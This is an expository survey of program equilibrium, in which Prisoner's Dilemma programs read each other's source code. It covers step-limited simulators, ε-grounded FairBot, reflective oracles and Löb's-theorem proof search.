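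Nakayama also asked whether a program could cooperate with all kin-recognisers, whatever their family. Such a program would have to decide whether any given program is a kin-recogniser, and Nakayama showed that this is harder than the halting problem. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which doesn't quite apply here because it covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, and z computes the same function as a kin-recogniser without being one.

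The result is still correct, and a direct construction proves it. For any program p, let w be the program that does the following on input y:

1. It runs p on y.
2. If p halts, it cooperates if y is kin to w and defects otherwise.

Then w is a kin-recogniser exactly when p halts on every input. Anyone who could recognise all kin-recognisers could therefore also recognise all total programs.

Recognising total programs is harder than the halting problem. With halting on a particular input, only the negative answers are out of reach. With totality, no procedure can confirm all the positive cases, and none can confirm all the negative ones. To see why, take any program p and input i, and build two more programs:

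- Program a ignores its own input and runs p on i. It is total exactly when p halts on i. A procedure that could confirm every case of non-totality would therefore confirm that p never halts on i, whenever this is true.
- Program b, on input n, runs p on i for n steps. It stops if p is still running and loops forever if p has halted. It is total exactly when p never halts on i, so a procedure that could confirm every case of totality would also confirm that p never halts.

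Running either procedure alongside p would solve the halting problem, so neither can exist. By the construction of w, it follows that no procedure can confirm all genuine kin-recognisers or expose all impostors.

An oracle for the halting problem would remove only half of this difficulty. With it, one could check whether a program gives the right answer on any particular input, so testing inputs one by one would eventually expose every impostor. But a genuine kin-recogniser has to be right on infinitely many inputs, and no procedure using the oracle can confirm this for every such program. Nakayama pointed out that a tournament organiser would face the same problem when trying to admit only programs that always reach a decision.

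## Running the other program under a step limit

A program that compares texts can cooperate only with opponents whose texts its designer anticipated. To respond sensibly to an unfamiliar opponent, a program has to find out what the opponent will do, and the most direct way is to run it. Howard remarked that at first glance this makes the tournament look easy, because a program can read its opponent's source, simulate the opponent with itself as input, and choose an action based on the result. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

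### Why two simulators never finish

If Row and Column both submit the plain simulator, Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's again, and so on. Each level waits for an action from the level below, and there is no lowest level. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes this as a loop in the flow of information, because each player's output depends on the other's.

The regress occurs only when both programs are simulators. Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that plain simulation works if the players submit their programs in turn. If Row has already submitted a plain simulator, Column gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Column will therefore submit a program that just cooperates, and Row's simulation ends at once. When both players submit at the same time, neither can count on the other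 to submit such a program.

### Howard's repair

Howard suggested simulating only a fixed number of steps, N, and playing D if the opponent has not answered by then. Let Sim(N, D) be this program, and Sim(N, C) the version that plays C instead. On any opponent, Sim does the following:

1. It runs the opponent on Sim's own source code for at most N steps.
2. If the opponent outputs an action within those steps, Sim outputs the same action.
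3. If not, Sim outputs its default action.

Sim halts against every opponent, including one that runs forever. If the opponent is deterministic and answers within N steps, Sim's forecast is correct.

How two such programs interact depends on how many steps simulation takes. To simulate one step of another program, Sim has to look up the instruction, record its effect and add one to the counter. Each simulated step therefore takes Sim at least one step of its own, and usually several.

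Suppose first that both players submit the same program with the same limit N. Then both copies reach the limit and play the default. To see why, suppose one copy's simulation of the other produced an answer after t steps, with t no greater than N. The two copies do identical work, so the first copy would also have to finish in t steps. But it would already have spent at least t steps on the simulation and would need at least one more to output its own answer, which is a contradiction.

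Now suppose that Row's limit is 1,000 and Column's is higher, that each simulated step takes 10 steps, and that starting up and giving the answer take another 50. Row still reaches its limit, because Column could answer within 1,000 steps only if its simulation of Row produced an answer sooner, and Row could answer that soon only if its simulation of Column produced an answer sooner still. Row then plays its default, after 10 × 1,000 + 50 = 10,050 steps.

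If Column's limit is 20,000, Column sees Row's default and copies it. If Column's limit is 5,000, Column runs out of time too, although its limit is five times Row's. The table gives the payoffs for every combination of defaults, with Row's first:

| Row's default | Column's default | Limits 1,000 and 5,000 | Limits 1,000 and 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| C | C | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
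| C | D | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| D | C | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the limits are close together, each player plays its own default, so reading the other's code makes no difference. When the limits are far apart, the default of the program with the smaller limit determines the outcome for both.

### What each default costs

Sim(N, D) cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only after its simulation of the opponent's program outputs C against it. But it defects against every cooperator that takes more than N steps, including copies of itself.

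Two copies of Sim(N, D) therefore get 1 each. This pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to a program that always cooperates. The remaining simulator would get C from its simulation almost immediately and copy it, raising both payoffs to 2. The new pair is not an equilibrium either, since the player with the simulator could replace it with a program that always defects and get 3.

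Two copies of Sim(N, C) cooperate and get 2 each. But a player can switch to a program that counts past N and then defects. The remaining copy of Sim reaches its step limit and cooperates, so the player who switched gets 3 and the other gets 0. Raising N doesn't help, because the new program can count further. It doesn't need N written into it either, because it can run Sim to the end and then defect, as the contrary program does.

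A random default is no better. Suppose each program, when it runs out of time, cooperates with probability p. Two copies then get an average of

2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p

each. A player who idles and then defects gets 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. So the idler gains p, and two copies are in equilibrium only if p is 0. A program that decides at random whether to simulate at all behaves differently, because it has no fixed limit for an idler to outlast.

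A designer can make copies of Sim(N, D) cooperate by adding a text comparison at the start, so that the program cooperates with an exact copy and simulates any other program. Two copies now get 2 each, and no other program can get more than 2 against them, so they form an equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBot, the combined program also cooperates with any other program that cooperates quickly. As with CliqueBot, however, the comparison fails if two versions differ only in spacing. Each then simulates the other until it reaches its step limit, and both defect.

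### Superior and inferior programs

Howard also considered a tournament in which every program has the same amount of time, but some run on faster computers. A "superior" program on a fast computer can always compute what an "inferior" program on a slow one will do. It then plays the same action, a strategy Howard called TAT-FOR-TAT.

The inferior program is in the position of the player in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor has put a million pounds in a box only if it predicted that the player would open that box alone. Dominance still recommends D, but an inferior program gets 1 if it defects against TAT-FOR-TAT and 2 if it cooperates, because the superior program copies its move.

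An inferior program is too slow to simulate the superior one, so Howard had it recognise the superior program from a listing stored as data. It cooperates if its opponent matches this listing or is a copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If several people write programs like this, each inferior type cooperates with its own copies and with the superior program, but not with the other inferior types. The superior program gets cooperation from every program, provided that it also recognises its own copies.

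For example, suppose two copies of the superior program and two copies of each of three inferior types all play each other once. A superior program gets 2 from each of its seven games, for a total of 14, without exploiting any other program. An inferior program gets 2 from each superior program, 2 from its own copy and 1 from each of the other four, for a total of 10.

The same idea yields a program that is in equilibrium with Sim(N, D). Let Row submit Sim(N, D), and let Column submit a program that cooperates with exactly that text and defects against everything else. Both cooperate if N is large enough for Row to simulate Column's comparison to the end. Neither gains by switching programs, because Column would defect against any other text, leaving Row with at most 1, and Column can't get more than 2 against Sim(N, D), which is unexploitable. The two programs cooperate despite being quite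 different, but Column's designer had to know Row's exact text beforehand.

### Howard's hierarchy

If the rules require only that a program stop eventually, there is no longer a fastest program. Howard imagined a hierarchy of simulators with increasing values of N, in which any program's moves, however complicated the program, could be forecast by some other program, and no "godlike program" would be superior to all the others.

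There is no top because any program that always stops is wrong about its own contrary program.

Howard's claim that every program has a forecaster is also true, but a larger N is not always enough. A program can look for the limit written in Sim's code, idle until Sim must have reached that limit, and then answer. This program always stops, because the limit is finite, but Sim(N, D) never gets its answer for any N. Forecasting it requires a program written for the purpose, which recognises its source code, runs it to the end without a limit, and defects against every other program. This forecaster always stops too, because the only program it runs always stops.

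A higher place in the hierarchy does little to help a program by itself. When Sim(20,000, D) meets Sim(1,000, D), it correctly predicts that the weaker program will defect, but the weaker program defects only because it runs out of steps. A population consisting only of such simulators would defect in every game. Howard's superior program did better because the inferior programs could recognise it without simulating it.

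### When a program gives no answer

The programs described so far supply their own defaults, but tournament rules can also specify what happens when a program gives no answer, normally by setting a deadline. A program can stall by missing the deadline or by answering just before it, after any simulators have given up. Most rules cover only missed deadlines.

Missing the deadline counts as defection, so a program gains nothing by running out the clock instead of playing D openly. Under this rule, a plain simulator works like Sim(N, D), where N depends on how much of the opponent it can run before the deadline. If missing the deadline counted as cooperation, the simulator would work like Sim(N, C), and an opponent could exploit it by defecting just before the deadline. A program that itself defaults to cooperation can be exploited this way under either rule.

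In a 2013 tournament, a program that gave no answer got the payoff it would have had for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Not answering therefore earned 0 instead of 1 against a defector and 2 instead of 3 against a cooperator, so defecting always scored higher. But a program could still benefit from making its opponent miss the deadline. One entrant, commenting on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, explained that their program waited nine seconds before defecting so that opponents trying to run it would time out. The entrant expected only 1 point from these opponents anyway, and the timeout reduced the opponents' score to 0. Lowering an opponent's score would be pointless in an ordinary game, but in a tournament it improves the entrant's ranking.

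To allow for buggy programs, Tennenholtz gave any player who submitted an invalid one a payoff below any in the original game, and gave all the other players a payoff above any in it. A program is invalid if its syntax is wrong or if it doesn't always determine a single action, so submitting a program that might never return an action is the worst thing a player can do. But a program may still idle for a finite time, so in a language with loops it could idle past the step limit of Sim(N, C).

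The large reward for the other players is safe only because a program's validity does not depend on the match. If a referee instead declared a program invalid whenever it missed a deadline, a player could idle until just before the deadline and then answer. An opponent simulating that player without its own limit would miss the deadline, and the player would receive more than the highest payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Disqualifying slow programs, as the organisers did in a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold that Filan took part in, creates a milder version of the same incentive, because a player can get a rival removed by stalling.

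One possible rule cancels the match if either program fails to answer within the step limit, and both players get 0. Stalling never gains points directly, because even mutual defection gives each player 1, but it does make a powerful threat. Suppose Row always cooperates, and Column's program defects if it recognises Row's exact text but otherwise runs forever. Row gets 0 and would still get 0 after switching to any other program, while Column gets 3 and cannot do better. It is therefore an equilibrium for Column to exploit Row completely. This could not happen under the usual rules, where Row can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. The seemingly neutral cancellation rule lowers that guaranteed payoff to 0. If Column's program instead cooperates with Row a quarter of the time, Row averages 0.5 and loses by switching.

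### Charging players for computing time

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) replaces the deadline with a gradual discount. Players may submit any program, and if a player's program answers after t steps, the player's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggested a value of about 1 − 10⁻¹² for the computers of the time, so a million steps would reduce the payoff by about a millionth. A player whose program never answers gets 0. If the opponent's program does answer, the opponent gets the best payoff that its action could have earned, discounted for its own running time. All payoffs in the original game must be at least 0, so that a player cannot avoid a negative payoff by submitting a program that runs forever.

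Fortnow's equilibrium program combines text comparison with simulation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it does the following:

1. It compares the opponent's text with the agreed program.
2. If they match, it cooperates.
3. If they do not match, it runs the opponent to the end, with no step limit.
4. If the opponent outputs an action, it defects.

Two copies each get 2δᵗ, where t is the time the comparison takes. A player who switches to a program that answers gets at most 1, and less if the program idles first. A player who switches to a program that never answers gets 0, as does the other player, whose program then never answers either. So neither player gains by switching as long as 2δᵗ is greater than 1. With Fortnow's δ, this holds for comparisons of up to almost 700 billion steps.

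Discounting payoffs for computing time does not deter stalling against Sim(N, C). Two copies of Sim(N, C) each use more than N steps before cooperating, so a player who idles just long enough and then defects has its payoff discounted no more than a copy's would be. Before discounting, that player gets 3, while a copy would get 2. Fortnow's program deters stalling because it waits as long as the opponent does and then punishes it.

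A punisher doesn't need simulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it always defects, but simulation helps in other games. In Matching Pennies, a punisher that doesn't know the other player's choice can do no better than toss a coin, which wins half the time on average. Fortnow's punisher sees the choice first and wins every time.

Fortnow also extended the range of cooperative outcomes. In the Battle of the Sexes, Tennenholtz's programs could not alternate between the two good outcomes because they randomised separately. Fortnow's players each write a random bit into their program. The programs read each other's bits, and both play *a* if the bits are equal and *b* if they differ. Neither player can change the odds by choosing their own bit dishonestly, because the other player's bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each player's average payoff is 1.5, minus a tiny penalty for computing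 time.

The method even works in a game that has no ordinary equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger gets 100. If they name the same number, each gets 50. The original game has no equilibrium because a player can always gain by naming a larger number. Fortnow's program names 1 if the opponent's text matches its own, and otherwise runs the opponent and adds one to its answer. When both players use this program, each names 1 and gets 50, and neither gains by switching because a player who switches to a different program gets 0.

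Penalizing computing time does remove some equilibria. In the uneven equilibrium described earlier, Row gets exactly 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection. With the penalty, Row does better by defecting immediately without reading Column's program. Row has to get slightly more than 1 for the equilibrium to hold.

The charge also doesn't stop the infinite regress when the two programs' texts differ. If two copies of Fortnow's program differ only by an added space, each treats the other as a deviator and runs it to find out how to punish it, so neither halts and both get 0. Two mismatched CliqueBots would instead defect and get almost 1 each.

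## Running the other program and stopping at random

A simulator with a fixed step limit has a weak point, because an opponent can idle past the limit and then defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, dropped the limit and let chance end the regress instead. On any opponent, Oesterheld's program does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates at once, without looking at the opponent.
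2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent on its own source code and outputs the same action as the opponent.

Oesterheld's name for this program is the ε-grounded Fair Bot, or GFB(ε) for short. GFB(0) is the plain simulator.

### Why two copies stop

When two copies meet, Row's copy usually runs Column's, which usually runs Row's again. Each new copy has a chance ε of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. The probability that none of the first n copies does so is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The chain therefore ends with probability one, although an endless chain is conceivable.

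The average chain has 1/ε copies. With ε = 0.01 that is 100, and only about one chain in 23,000 gets past 1,000. The last copy cooperates, the copy that ran it does the same, and so on back to the first. Column's run uses separate random numbers and may have a very different length, but it also ends in cooperation, so both players get 2.

These figures count copies, not computing steps. They assume that the programming language has a built-in instruction for running another program, so that each copy takes about as long as the one before. If each copy instead needed 10 steps to simulate one step of the next, every extra level would multiply the running time by 10. The chain would still end with probability one, but for any ε up to 0.9 the average running time would be infinite, because the running time of long chains grows at least as fast as their probability falls.

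Filan found the program wasteful even with such an instruction, since a smaller ε means more calls that achieve nothing. Oesterheld agreed and suggested a compiler that recognises the pattern and draws the length of the chain at random without making the calls. For two copies of GFB, the compiler could skip the draw too, because every length gives the same answer.

### When cooperation is an equilibrium

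Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q against GFB(ε). GFB's simulation gives the opponent exactly the input it gets in the real match, so the simulated opponent also cooperates with probability q. GFB therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, each player gets 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. The opponent's average payoff is

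1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

Against GFB, a program that always defects gets 1 + 2ε, and one that always cooperates gets 2. If ε is below 1/2, the payoff rises with q, so no program does better than one that cooperates, and two copies of GFB are in equilibrium. At exactly 1/2, every opponent gets 2. Above 1/2, GFB cooperates so often regardless of its opponent that defecting gives a higher payoff. The bound depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and exploiting a cooperator gives 4, so the bound is 2/3.

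A smaller ε makes the chains longer but reduces the loss against defectors. Against a program that always defects, GFB(0.01) averages 0.99 and the defector 1.02. So GFB(0.01), unlike Sim(N, D), is exploitable, but only in one game out of a hundred. Oesterheld compared GFB to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated game that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit for tat also loses a little to a defector, in the first round. The same method converts any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move into a program that is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

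The two players' programs don't have to match. Versions of GFB cooperate with each other even if their spacing or values of ε differ. Only one of the two values has to be above zero, so GFB(ε) also forms a cooperative equilibrium with the plain simulator, which never halts against a copy of itself. CliqueBot still defects against GFB.

### Opponents that never stop

Against a program that runs forever, GFB cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise runs forever too, so it does not solve the halting problem. If both programs run forever, the rules of the game must assign each player an action.

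The equilibrium still holds if the rules assign the same action to every program that returns none. A player who switches to an endless loop then gets 1 + 2ε if returning no action counts as defection, the same as a program that always defects, and 2 if it counts as cooperation. But if missing a deadline counts as cooperation, an opponent can stall and exploit GFB, just as it can exploit the plain simulator.

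An opponent that is not an endless loop can also trap GFB, by running it more than once. Suppose the opponent runs GFB twice before answering, and let h be the probability that GFB halts against it. GFB halts if it cooperates at once, or if both of the opponent's runs halt:

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). For ε below 1/2, the smaller solution is the probability that GFB halts, so with ε = 0.01 it halts about 1% of the time.

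### The match with a contrary program

The contrary program K runs GFB on K's source code and outputs the opposite of GFB's action. If K ran the plain simulator instead, it would run forever. With GFB, K halts with probability one, because each call to GFB has a chance of ending the chain of simulations.

Let x be the probability that GFB cooperates with K. K then cooperates with probability 1 − x, so

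x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(2 − ε).

Tracing the chain gives the same result. The last copy of GFB cooperates and each K on the way back reverses the action, so GFB cooperates when the number of reversals is even. With ε = 0.01, x is about 0.503. This is close to 1/2, the probability of cooperating that stays the same under reversal, even though reversal changes any single action.

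K gains nothing from this. It averages about 1.51, less than the 2 that it would get by cooperating. GFB averages about 1.49.

GFB matches its opponent's probability of cooperating. If the opponent halts with probability one against GFB, GFB's probability is at least as high as the opponent's and at most ε higher. GFB does not predict what K will do in a particular match. The two programs draw their random numbers separately and choose different actions about half the time.

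### More than two players

In a three-player game, when a program runs both of the others, each of them starts two more runs. Cooper and colleagues showed that this leads to the same equation for h, so three such programs usually run forever.

One remedy is to run only one other player's program, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where anyone who sees a defection can punish everybody by defecting. But Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can punish only by moving money between players 2 and 3. If player 1's simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 1 can't tell whether to fine player 2 or player 3, because player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation.

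Their solution gives all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then does the following:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it plays an opening move without running anything.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the list, with between one and T numbers missing from the front.
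4. It treats the results as the first T rounds of a repeated game, and plays the next move of some strategy for that game.

Every program run in step 3 has a smaller T than the program that runs it, so the simulations are at most T levels deep. There are still so many that the average running time is infinite if ε is below 1/2. But most are duplicates, since each round contains only one distinct run per player. A program that stores and reuses results finishes in an average time that grows only polynomially with 1/ε, as long as the repeated-game strategy is fast to compute.

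With a small enough ε, these programs can achieve in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimax payoff. More payoffs are feasible here than in Tennenholtz's theorem, because the players can use the shared numbers to coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, they can get 1.5 each, which is impossible with Tennenholtz's programs.

The programs may also have private random numbers, which make their behaviour harder to check. Ideally, a simulator would punish an opponent for using private numbers only if they affect the opponent's action, but by Rice's theorem no general method can determine whether they do. Cooper and colleagues' program instead checks whether the opponent reads any of its own private numbers, and can punish it if it does.

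### What simulation cannot reach without shared random numbers

If every program has only its own random numbers, each can still count its own T and run the others on shortened versions of its own list. This is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. In all games with this property, the programs can achieve any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and strictly above the minimax payoffs. In other games, they may not be able to achieve all such payoffs.

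Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who share 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If more than one defects, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each and the third pirate gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer for 1 piece. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9. Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, so programs that compare text can achieve 10 each, as can programs that simulate each other if they share random numbers.

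Now suppose the numbers are private and pirate 1 switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4. Each of the other two pirates sees a defection in its simulations with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both hire them at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages at least 10.66. Running more simulations doesn't help them, because pirate 1 can base its choice on a random number that stays the same in all the simulations that another program runs.

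A cleverer simulator could not avoid this, because the proof covers all programs that use each other's code only by running it, provided that they don't punish by not halting. A program's depth is the number of levels of simulation below it, which varies with its random numbers. If a player deviates only at depth t or more, another program can detect this only at depth t + 1 or more.

Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from that depth on. To deter this, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect from depth t + 1 on. To deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

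Some simulators do better than the grounded ones in particular games. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 then either returns $4 or greedily keeps everything. If player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the program returns the $4, a program that is greedy with probability q averages

(1 − q)(2 + 4q),

which peaks at 2.25 when q is 1/4. A little greed therefore pays. If player 1 runs the program twice with fresh random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4, the average is

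(1 − q)²(2 + 4q),

which is highest when q is 0. Player 2 can do no better than submit a program that simply returns the money. Because this program runs nothing itself, running it twice doesn't set off an endless cascade. Cooper and colleagues left open exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve without shared random numbers.

### Halting oracles and reflective oracles

None of these simulators can handle an opponent that never halts. A program with a halting oracle could, because it would run an ordinary opponent only after the oracle confirmed that the run would end.

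But the opponents may have the oracle too. A contrary program with a halting oracle can run any total program that uses the oracle and take the opposite action. The oracle cannot predict this, because it covers only programs that don't use an oracle. A stronger oracle could cover programs that use the first one, but not programs that use the stronger oracle itself, and the same limit applies at every level.

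*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. In a program game, each question is whether a given program M cooperates with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random each time.

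Suppose M asks the oracle whether M cooperates with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, M never cooperates, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, M always cooperates, so the answer is also wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can answer all questions consistently in this way.

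If every player uses a reflective oracle to find the action with the higher expected payoff, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect because defecting is dominant, so prediction alone doesn't bring about cooperation.

A program can instead use the oracle to copy its opponent. Suppose two programs each ask whether the other cooperates with probability greater than 1/2, and cooperate if the answer is yes. The oracle can consistently answer yes to both or no to both, so the outcome depends on which reflective oracle the players have. Oesterheld's ε removes this ambiguity if the programs copy probabilities, which they can do by asking about different values of p. Each cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with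 the same probability as its opponent. If the two overall probabilities are x and y, then

x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x,

and the only solution is x = y = 1.

These programs get an answer from the oracle even when the opponent runs forever. The oracle can count endless runs as cooperation, defection or a mixture of the two, as long as all its answers remain consistent. The program that queried the oracle can then act, but the answer doesn't show that the opponent will never halt.

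### Approximating a reflective oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could compute the oracle's probability of answering yes to within 1/3, a contrary program could estimate that probability for the question about its own action, and then deterministically do the opposite. Its action would be certain, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

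Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, although there may be no way to tell how close the current guess is. Halting is limit-computable too, because one can guess "runs forever" until the program stops and then switch to "halts". The guess changes at most once, but while it is still "runs forever", there may be no way to tell whether it will change.

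Leike and colleagues' construction works through a numbered list of all possible questions. At stage k, it chooses approximate answers to the first k questions, runs the programs in those questions for k steps, and checks the answers for contradictions. If every choice at some stage leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many choices, so every answer eventually settles, but there is no general way to know when. A program that stops at a fixed stage is an ordinary total program, so anyone can write a contrary program for it.

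A reflective oracle therefore cannot decide halting in general. If every reflective oracle could, a program could use the limit-computable one to work out that oracle's answer to a question about the program itself, and then do the opposite.

Leike and colleagues wanted to model players who learn about each other in a long game. Players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition economists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet, because a player who responds optimally to a class of strategies usually needs a strategy from outside the class. The class of strategies that use a reflective oracle avoids this problem. With discounted payoffs, it includes an optimal reply even to computable opponents that have no computable best reply.

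In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended reflective oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number. They also gave limit-computable strategies that converge to approximate Nash equilibria in every computable game, even if the players don't know which game they are in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a related oracle for predictors whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents that use the same predictor, and proves that such an oracle exists.

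Players that use reflective oracles must all consult the same one. Suppose two programs each copy the other's likelier action, but the first uses an oracle that answers yes about such pairs and the second uses one that answers no. Each oracle is consistent about programs that use it, but the first player cooperates while the second defects, so the first gets 0.

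## Searching for a proof that the other program cooperates

Simulators find out what an opponent does by running it, but reading the code can be much quicker. Suppose an opponent counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and then cooperates. No computer could run it to the end, but anyone who reads the code can see that it will finish counting and then cooperate. A program can reason like this too, by searching for a formal proof about its opponent.

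### Formal proof, truth and provability

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in a precise symbolic language. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, and the last one is the statement proved.

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has induction: if something holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number. PA is only about numbers, but Gödel numbers can stand for programs and for complete records of their runs. Y(X) = C then becomes the statement that some number encodes a record of Y running on X and outputting C.

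A statement is provable in PA if it has a proof from these axioms. Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then it cannot prove some true statements about numbers. One of them is that PA is consistent.

If Y(X) is C, then PA can prove it, because one can turn the record of the run into a proof step by step. But PA cannot prove every true statement that something never happens, such as that a program never halts.

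### FairBot

FairBot goes through all proofs in PA, shortest first, and cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If no such proof exists, it defects.

If PA is sound, no opponent Y can exploit FairBot, because a proof that Y cooperates guarantees that it does. If Y halts, PA only has to be consistent. If Y defected, PA could prove this from the record of the run, so a proof that Y cooperates would make PA inconsistent.

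Conversely, if Y halts and cooperates with FairBot, a proof of this exists and FairBot will find it. FairBot therefore cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it, which no total program can do. FairBot is not total because, when no proof exists, it searches forever and never reaches the instruction to defect.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the players as formulas of arithmetic instead of programs. A player cooperates if its formula is true and defects if it is false, whether or not any program could compute whether the formula is true.

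FairBot cooperates with its own copy, because each copy finds a proof that the other will cooperate. It might seem that the two would run forever, as two copies of the plain simulator do, since each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □S stand for the arithmetical statement that S has a proof in PA. Löb's theorem is:

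If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

The condition □S → S states that S is true if PA can prove it. Anyone who trusts PA will believe this about every S, but according to the theorem, PA can prove the condition only for statements S that it can prove anyway. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's result about consistency is a special case. If S is a contradiction, □S → S amounts to the statement that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves a contradiction.

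Vladimir Slepnev applied Löb's theorem to programs in a forum post, *AI cooperation in practice*. Program A has access to its own source code and checks all proofs up to an enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1, and 0 otherwise. Let S be the statement that A returns 1. Leaving the length limit aside for now, PA can prove □S → S from A's code, because if a proof of S exists, A will find it and return 1. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, so A finds a proof and returns 1.

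### Why two FairBots cooperate

Slepnev also proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof and gave a version for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. PA can prove each of these lines:

1. □B → A. If B has a proof, the first FairBot finds it and cooperates.
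2. □A → B. The same is true of the second FairBot.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of each half.
5. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 4 and 3.
6. A and B. This follows from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Since PA proves line 6, there is a proof of A and a proof of B. Each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

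### Where the regress goes

Critch, Dennis and Russell report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what this kind of proof-searching program does against a copy of itself. About 95% guessed that it defects. Most of them imagined a proof that the first program finds a proof that the second finds a proof, and so on, which would never fit into a finite text.

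The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this nesting by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then S". Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can refer to its own source code. Assume that PA proves □S → S.

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then PA can also prove that Ψ is provable, by checking the proof.
2. Ψ states that if Ψ is provable, then S. PA can combine this with the result of step 1 to derive S. So if Ψ is provable, S is provable.
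3. By the assumption, S is true if it is provable. So if Ψ is provable, S is true.
4. This is exactly what Ψ states, so steps 1 to 3 have proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ is provable, S follows by step 3.

PA can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so PA proves S.

With two FairBots, S is the statement that both cooperate. The proof uses only one fact about each FairBot, which is clear from the code, that it will cooperate if a suitable proof exists. There is no need to trace either program's search.

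A proof about a run can be far shorter than the run itself, as with the opponent that counts to 10¹⁰⁰. A simulation can't take this shortcut, so two copies of Sim(N, D) always reach their limits.

Whether two FairBots cooperate or defect depends on which action they need a proof for, since each would be doing the same as the other in both cases. In a longer version of *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev describes a program that first looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. It returns 1, the first value it checks. Similarly, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects will defect against its own copy.

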